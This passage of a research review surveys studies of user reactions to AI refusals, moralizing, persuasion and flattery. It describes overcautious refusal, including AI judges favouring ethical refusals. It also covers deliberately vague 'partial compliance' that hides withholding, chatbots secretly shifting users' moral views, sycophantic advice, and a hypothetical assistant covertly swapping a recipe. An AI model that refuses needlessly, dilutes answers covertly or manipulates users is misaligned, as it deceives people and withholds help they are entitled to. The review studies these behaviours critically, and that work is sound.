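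In HH-RLHF, an older collection of ratings from Anthropic, by contrast, answers that engaged with violent or illegal requests were 14 points less likely to win than answers that refused. The kind of request and the instructions to raters probably matter as much as the raters' own values. Arena visitors choose their own requests and often come to test what a model will do, so they are unusually likely to dislike a refusal.

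In PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics, answers in which the assistant declined to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic lost 14 points, while those in which it asserted a definite opinion instead of staying neutral lost 8. Answers with substantive information about abortion gained 11. These participants seem to have wanted the assistant to engage with the subject without telling them what to conclude, which roughly matches the guidance in OpenAI's Model Spec.

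In another collection, Community Alignment, the answers that did worst emphasized sustainability and eco-friendly options, and they lost 34 points. Recommending a green hotel is neither a refusal nor moralizing in itself, but it can bring in a value that the traveler didn't mention. Voters may have resented that, or they may just have wanted a different hotel. Movva and colleagues note that their method finds correlations, not causes.

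### Who keeps talking after a refusal

Most users never vote on an assistant's responses. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied what users did after a refusal in two large collections of real conversations. Because models' answers are partly random, a model may refuse a request one time and comply with it another. For example, one GPT-4 model received the same request ten times for a story in which one character from the film *Encanto* hypnotizes another to act like a dog. It refused nine times and complied once. By comparing identical or very similar requests, Kireyev could estimate how a refusal affected the chance that the user would send another message.

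Kireyev had enough data for 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations. In seven, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points. In the other six, it had no clear effect. Comparisons that ignored what users had asked would have exaggerated the effect. Users of Koala, an early chatbot, were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but only 3 points less likely once Kireyev adjusted for their requests, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

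His method can't separate the effect of a refusal from the effect of its wording. But he found that for one version of GPT-4, short refusals lost 16.6 points and long ones lost 9.6, which is consistent with Pasch's finding about length.

People can continue a conversation without being satisfied with it. In 78% of their written replies to refusals, one group of GPT-3.5 users retried or escalated the request. The forum user who argued with ChatGPT for over an hour would count as highly engaged. A satisfied user, such as a cook who gets a good recipe, may have no reason to write again.

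### AI judges and the next generation of assistants

Developers increasingly use AI models to rate answers because people are slow and expensive. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) gave the same Arena pairs to two AI judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B, and asked them to choose the better answer. The adjusted effects are changes in the chance of winning compared with a normal answer, in percentage points:

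| | Human voters | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusals that won | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Technical refusals that won | 16% | 27% | 24% |
| Adjusted effect of an ethical refusal | −32 | −12 | −23 |
| Adjusted effect of a technical refusal | −20 | −20 | −29 |
| Adjusted effect of an ethical disclaimer | −6 | −5 | −11 |

The AI judges declared far fewer ties than people did, which raises the win rates of every kind of answer, so the jump from 8% to 31% exaggerates the disagreement. The order of the refusals is better evidence, because people preferred technical refusals to ethical ones, while both judges ranked the ethical ones higher. Pasch calls this leniency towards ethical refusals "moderation bias" and suggests it arises because developers trained the judges themselves to refuse on ethical grounds.

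If so, AI ratings could make the habit self-perpetuating. A judge that favors ethical refusals would reward a new assistant for making them, and that assistant might later judge its successors. This is a prediction, because Pasch didn't study any model's training. The risk also depends on what the developer has the judge assess. Pasch had the judges pick the better answer overall, whereas Mu and colleagues had their grader check only narrow points, such as whether a refusal was judgmental.

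For ethical disclaimers, however, the GPT-4o judge gave about the same penalty as people did, and the Llama judge gave a larger one. On this evidence, training on AI ratings would encourage assistants to refuse on ethical grounds, but not to help and then moralize.

Training an assistant on users' votes without correcting them would make it lecture less but also more willing to help with things it should refuse. Movva and colleagues found that Arena voters' dislike of refusals often led them to prefer toxic answers. When the researchers relabelled those examples before training, the resulting model scored 37% better on a safety test, with no loss in general performance.

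## What controlled experiments show

People who vote against a refusal may mind the missing answer, the tone or both. An experimenter can separate these by giving everyone the same request and varying only one feature of the reply. Experiments can also measure whether a reply changes what people believe is right, which votes and complaints can't show. This needs to be measured separately from annoyance, because a reply can cause either one without the other.

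### How people rate refusals

Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, ran two studies of refusals, one on requests beyond a model's abilities and one on requests restricted by policy. They compared four styles: a brief denial with no reason, a factual refusal, a diverting one and an opinionated one. Qin, Fan and Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, use the same labels for refusals of writing requests. In that paper, a factual refusal explains what an AI can't do, a diverting one suggests other activities, and an opinionated one says it is inappropriate to ask an AI for this.

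Participants in the 2024 studies found bare refusals significantly more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than the other styles. They generally appreciated diverting refusals. Of the four styles, the opinionated refusal is the closest to a refusal with comment, so people may prefer even a disapproving reason to none.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of responses by having 480 people in the United States rate eight answers each. The requests sounded harmless, and participants read a short description of the motive to imagine behind them. For instance, a request for classic jokes came either from a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or from someone who wanted jokes to use against particular groups.

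GPT-4o had written five answers to each request in advance. These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, calculated from the effects that Zheng and colleagues estimated:

| Response | What it does | Frustration | Transparency | Ethical appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Gives a complete, specific answer | 2.30 | 5.35 | 5.96 |
| Partial compliance | Gives vague, general information without saying that anything is missing | 3.41 | 4.41 | 5.34 |
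| Redirection | Declines openly and offers related information | 4.57 | 3.58 | 4.25 |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason | 4.61 | 4.25 | 4.51 |
| Flat refusal | Declines and adds nothing | 5.15 | 2.72 | 3.60 |

A flat refusal raised frustration by 2.85 points compared with full compliance, while partial compliance raised it by 1.11. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend partial compliance, which they think "acknowledges user autonomy while maintaining safety boundaries."

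The claim about autonomy is hard to accept. The paper defines partial compliance as a response that seems cooperative but is "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete," and says it creates an "illusion of compliance." This is covert dilution, which OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to avoid. A cook who asks how long to sear foie gras and is told that "timing depends on thickness and temperature" might conclude that nobody knows a better answer.

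Participants rated partial compliance as slightly more transparent than the explained refusal, in which the chatbot said it was withholding something. The gap is small and could be due to chance, but a response that conceals a refusal should have scored much lower. People can't easily judge a chatbot's openness from the conversation alone. Participants did rate partial compliance 1.34 points less compliant than a full answer, so they noticed that they had received less, though they may not have realized that the chatbot had held back on purpose.

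Redirection is the closest of the five responses to a safe completion, and it frustrated people about as much as an explained refusal did. Honesty might explain why it did worse than partial compliance, but so might content, because redirection moves to a safer subject and partial compliance does not. An experiment could test the effect of honesty by showing people the same vague answer with and without the sentence "I've left out the specifics."

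Zheng and colleagues conclude that users' motives had a negligible effect on their ratings, and that the best predictor was how well the response matched their expectations. But participants rated this match and their frustration within moments of each other, and someone annoyed by an answer is likely to say it wasn't what they expected.

Motive also made some difference to how people reacted to open refusals. Compared with full help with a well-meant request, a flat refusal raised frustration by about 3.3 points when the imagined motive was harmless and 2.8 when it was malicious. It lowered ratings of ethical appropriateness by about 3.1 and 2.0 points, respectively. People therefore reacted less negatively to flat refusals when the imagined motive was malicious. Zheng and colleagues conclude that malicious motives made reactions to refusals worse, but they base this on individual terms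 in their analysis that make sense only when added together. With partial compliance, motive made almost no difference to frustration.

Zheng and colleagues also tested how six AI scoring systems, five of them reward models, ranked the five responses. The systems often ranked partial compliance last among the refusals, and several ranked flat refusals first when the motive was malicious. The researchers regard this as a failure of training to reflect what users want, though a developer who objects to covertly diluted answers might welcome the low ranking of partial compliance.

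### Refusals without a moral reason

People dislike refusals even when the refusals have nothing to do with morality. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each read 18 answers to general-knowledge questions, some true and some false. For four of the five groups, a few of the answers were refusals, worded "I'm unable to answer that question." Two of these four groups also got a reason, either that the AI couldn't find enough information or that the information conflicted.

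Here is how satisfied people were with the refusals, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Two refusals in 18 answers | Four refusals in 18 answers |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Reason | 1.91 | 1.41 |

Refusals without a reason scored close to the minimum, although nobody could have taken them for criticism. So if a cook asked for a foie gras recipe and gave a low rating to a refusal without a reason, that wouldn't show that the cook felt judged.

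Giving a reason for refusing helped when refusals were rare, but the smaller improvement when they were frequent could be due to chance. Nahar and colleagues used only two stock reasons, so people who saw four refusals read each reason twice, and the repetition may have made the reasons sound like excuses. A cook who asks for several recipes and gets the same sentence about force-feeding each time may also stop finding it informative.

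Satisfaction was also a poor measure of how well an answer served people. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they could tell that the false answers were less accurate than true ones. An AI that gave nine false answers and never refused got an average rating of 3.38 across the whole session, while one that gave eight false answers and two refusals with reasons got 3.21.

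### Refusing writers for their own good

Qin, Fan and Zhu studied whether a chatbot could help creative writers depend less on AI by giving deliberately paternalistic refusals to ordinary requests, such as one for a story outline. The 22 writers brought work in progress and read refusals in several tones. Each refusal combined the opinionated, factual and diverting approaches, so the study can't isolate the effect of any of them. The study used long interviews rather than a controlled experiment, but it shows how differently people can react to the same disapproval.

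Writers who thought of AI as a tool tended to prefer factual explanations, and some found the opinionated ones "scolding." Others wanted a sympathetic collaborator, and one of them found the opinionated explanations "caring" because they were about what writing should be rather than about the writer. This group objected to personal criticism. In the harshest tone, the chatbot told a writer it wouldn't "spoon-feed your narrative laziness." But a few writers liked being provoked, and one said it could make them want to take up the challenge.

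Some writers reconsidered how they worked after a refusal. One had been ready to use whatever the AI produced but decided to look for more material first. Another wanted to be refused during "any creative process" because they thought creativity develops the brain.

These reactions fit the view that consent matters, because the writers had agreed to take part and knew that the chatbot would refuse them. A novelist on deadline who got the same refusals from an ordinary writing program would have more reason to complain.

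### Correcting people who didn't ask

Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, come closer to testing unrequested commentary. Their 158 participants imagined being someone who had resolved to behave better in some way and was about to do the opposite. In the personal scenarios, this meant eating fast food, for example, or buying a bigger television. In the societal ones, it might mean flying to visit a relative or watering plants with a hose. When participants told a chatbot their plan, it tried to correct them in one of three styles. They then rated its message from 1 to 7:

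| Style | What the chatbot does | Threat to freedom | Anger | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Says what the user should not do and what to do instead | 2.75 | 2.45 | 2.62 |
| Polite | Asks whether the user has considered an alternative | 2.00 | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| Slip of the tongue | Starts to criticize the plan, hesitates, then suggests an alternative | 2.83 | 2.39 | 3.00 |

The threat score combines three statements, which say that the message threatened the person's freedom to choose, tried to manipulate them, and tried to pressure them. The direct style, which gave a plain instruction, made people feel more threatened than the polite style did. The slip of the tongue, in which the chatbot expressed disapproval and then half-retracted it, had about the same effect. For example, the chatbot might call a meal "perhaps not the most health-conscious choice" before suggesting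 a salad.

Even so, every average was below the middle of the scale, meaning people mostly disagreed that the chatbot had threatened their freedom. This may be because they were only imagining the plan, or because the chatbot was reminding them of a resolution the scenario said they had made. The second reason would not apply to an assistant that criticizes foie gras, since the cook never resolved to avoid it.

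The personal scenarios resemble lectures about prudence, while the societal ones are closer to moral commentary. Direct correction made people slightly angrier in the societal scenarios (2.63) than in the personal ones (2.26). The difference falls just short of statistical significance, so it only weakly suggests that moral lectures annoy people more than lectures about prudence.

The polite style was both the least threatening and the most persuasive. This is useful for a health service that wants people to eat vegetables, but it complicates measuring intrusion by how intrusive a comment feels, because the comments people resist most may have the least influence on them.

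Cox and colleagues compared ways of correcting people. They didn't include a chatbot that accepted the plan without comment, so their results can't show how much worse any correction is than none. They also didn't include a chatbot that refused a request.

### Whether chatbots change moral views

In 2023, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl reported in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* that ChatGPT gave contradictory advice about whether to sacrifice one life to save five. The advice still influenced people's own answers, and they underestimated how much.

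More recent models can change people's minds too. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) used two versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one person, in one version, or pushes one person off a footbridge to stop it, in the other. The 130 participants gave an answer and then read a language model's counterarguments. More than 30% reversed their judgment in each version. Some people change their answers whenever they reconsider a dilemma, so the arguments may not account for every reversal.

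In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether such changes last. They built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules and another that reasoned from overall consequences. They randomly assigned 124 people to discuss 20 dilemmas with one or the other. Participants judged the same dilemmas a week before the discussion, just after discussing each one, and two weeks later.

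A single answer to a dilemma can reflect both concern for rules and concern for consequences. Lyu and colleagues therefore used a method that estimates the two separately from the whole set of answers. Each chatbot strengthened the concern it argued from and left the other unchanged. These are the gaps between the two groups, in standard deviations:

| | Just after the discussion | Two weeks later |
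|---|---|---|
| Concern for rules | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Concern for consequences | 0.98 | 0.73 |

The gaps were large at first and still substantial two weeks later. A second experiment found that the shifts carried over to people's opinions of social and political policies. Lyu and colleagues point out that the moral principles developers build in to restrict a model's behavior can also change the morality of its users.

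But these participants each exchanged about 50 messages with a chatbot meant to discuss morality. A paragraph about ducks under a recipe exposes a cook to much less moral discussion, and the cook may skip it.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 participants rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings, and four with a neutral one. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency on acts a participant had judged harshly and for strictness on acts they had judged mildly.

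When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating of the acts discussed rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 about two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and was 7.0 at the follow-up. Ratings of the acts people had discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed.

Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, which would look the same as successful persuasion here. The researchers say further analyses ruled this out, but only 26 people contributed to the results on strictness, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

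Participants liked the two chatbots about equally and found them equally convincing, so their ratings didn't show which one was changing people's views. The researchers infer that people hadn't noticed the manipulation. That is plausible, though people can also notice an argument and not mind it.

### When people know about the persuasion

Telling people in advance that a chatbot will try to persuade them seems to make it less persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a card before the conversation that disclosed that the chatbot was meant to persuade them and showed its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on each of the 60 British policy issues studied, by an estimated 2 points or more.

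The researchers chose issues on which chatbots were known to be persuasive, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere. Still, people apparently weigh an argument differently when they know it was designed to persuade them. A cook gets a similar warning when an assistant says outright that "foie gras is cruel", but not when its recipe just calls chicken livers "the modern choice".

### When an assistant never disapproves

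Removing all moral criticism also has effects. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* describes experiments in which more than 2,400 people discussed personal conflicts with either a flattering chatbot or a less flattering one. Some discussed a conflict of their own, and others discussed one posted on Reddit, where readers had agreed that the poster was in the wrong.

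People who talked to the flattering chatbot became surer that they were right and said they were less likely to apologize. They also trusted its answers more and were more willing to use it again. Participants rated both kinds of chatbot as equally objective, perhaps partly because the flattery often came in neutral, academic language. When a user asked about having pretended to be unemployed for two years to test a girlfriend, one model replied that this seemed to stem from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship."

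Criticizing that user wouldn't have been moralizing, because the user had asked whether they were in the wrong. The experiments show that an answer can distort someone's moral judgment without expressing disapproval, and that people may reward such answers. A developer that removed every criticism users disliked would therefore risk replacing one kind of pressure on their judgment with another. The experiments don't show that assistants should volunteer moral opinions in response to everyday requests, such as what to make for dinner.

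Real conversations are harder to interpret because they have no control group. The users in *Who's in Charge?* who treated an assistant as a moral arbiter accepted its descriptions of their behavior as pathological or virtuous. Only an experiment could show whether the assistant changed their values or whether people who already wanted someone else to decide were the ones who kept asking.

### The missing experiment

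None of these experiments varied whether the chatbot helped independently of whether it commented. Zheng and colleagues compared ways of refusing but never added a moral comment to a completed task. Cox and colleagues compared ways of commenting, using a chatbot that had no task to refuse. The persuasion experiments measured people's beliefs but not whether they felt respected by the chatbot.

A suitable experiment would randomly assign people to the four main answers from the foie gras example: the plain recipe, the recipe with comment, the bare refusal and the refusal with comment. The comment would be worded the same both times. Participants should choose from several real tasks on which decent people disagree, such as finding a recipe, planning a hunting trip or writing an advertisement for a casino. If foie gras were the only task, the results might reflect people's views on foie gras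 more than their reactions to the assistant.

Suppose that people rated the threat to their freedom from 1 to 7, with these invented averages:

| | No comment | Comment | Effect of the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 1.5 | 2.5 | +1.0 |
| Refusal | 3.0 | 4.5 | +1.5 |
| Effect of refusing | +1.5 | +2.0 | |

In this example, the bare refusal is more threatening than the recipe with comment, by 3.0 to 2.5. The comment also does more damage after a refusal than after a recipe, and the difference between those effects is called the interaction:

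(4.5 − 3.0) − (2.5 − 1.5) = 0.5

A positive interaction would mean that refusing and commenting make each other worse, while a negative one would mean that the comment partly makes up for the refusal, perhaps by explaining it.

The experiment would need about 390 people for each answer, or roughly 1,570 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two answers. Detecting an interaction of the same size would take about 3,140 people.

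Besides collecting ratings of threat, researchers should ask whether participants felt that the assistant had treated them as capable of deciding for themselves, and measure this separately from satisfaction. They could then offer a choice with real consequences, such as a voucher for either foie gras or mushroom pâté, and record who looks for the recipe elsewhere. Participants would rate the morality of force-feeding, along with several unrelated practices so that the purpose wasn't obvious, before the task and again two weeks later.

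It would also help to give half the participants a cookbook or a second assistant, and the other half only the one assistant. If autonomy depends mainly on having options, a refusal should do much less damage when participants can easily get the recipe elsewhere. A comment should be about equally insulting to both groups.

Different patterns of results would support different answers:

| Result | What it would favor |
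|---|---|
| Refusals restrict what people end up doing and feel worse than comments, mainly when there is no alternative | Refusing is more intrusive, because it removes options |
| People with the recipe and comment feel less respected than people with a bare refusal | Commenting is more intrusive, because it slights the user's judgment |
| The comment changes views, and people can explain the reason that persuaded them | The comment worked more like an honest argument than like pressure |
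| The comment changes choices, but people can't give a reason or wish they hadn't been pushed | The comment put pressure on their judgment |
| A bare refusal changes moral views as much as a comment does | Users read disapproval into refusals, so removing the comment doesn't remove the judgment |

An experiment could find both that refusals restrict people's choices more than comments do and that comments make people feel more disrespected. The answer would then still depend on which kind of autonomy matters more.

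A fifth group should receive the swapped recipe. These participants might at first report as much freedom as those who got the real one, because they would not know that the assistant had overruled them. The researchers should then tell them about the chicken livers and ask again.
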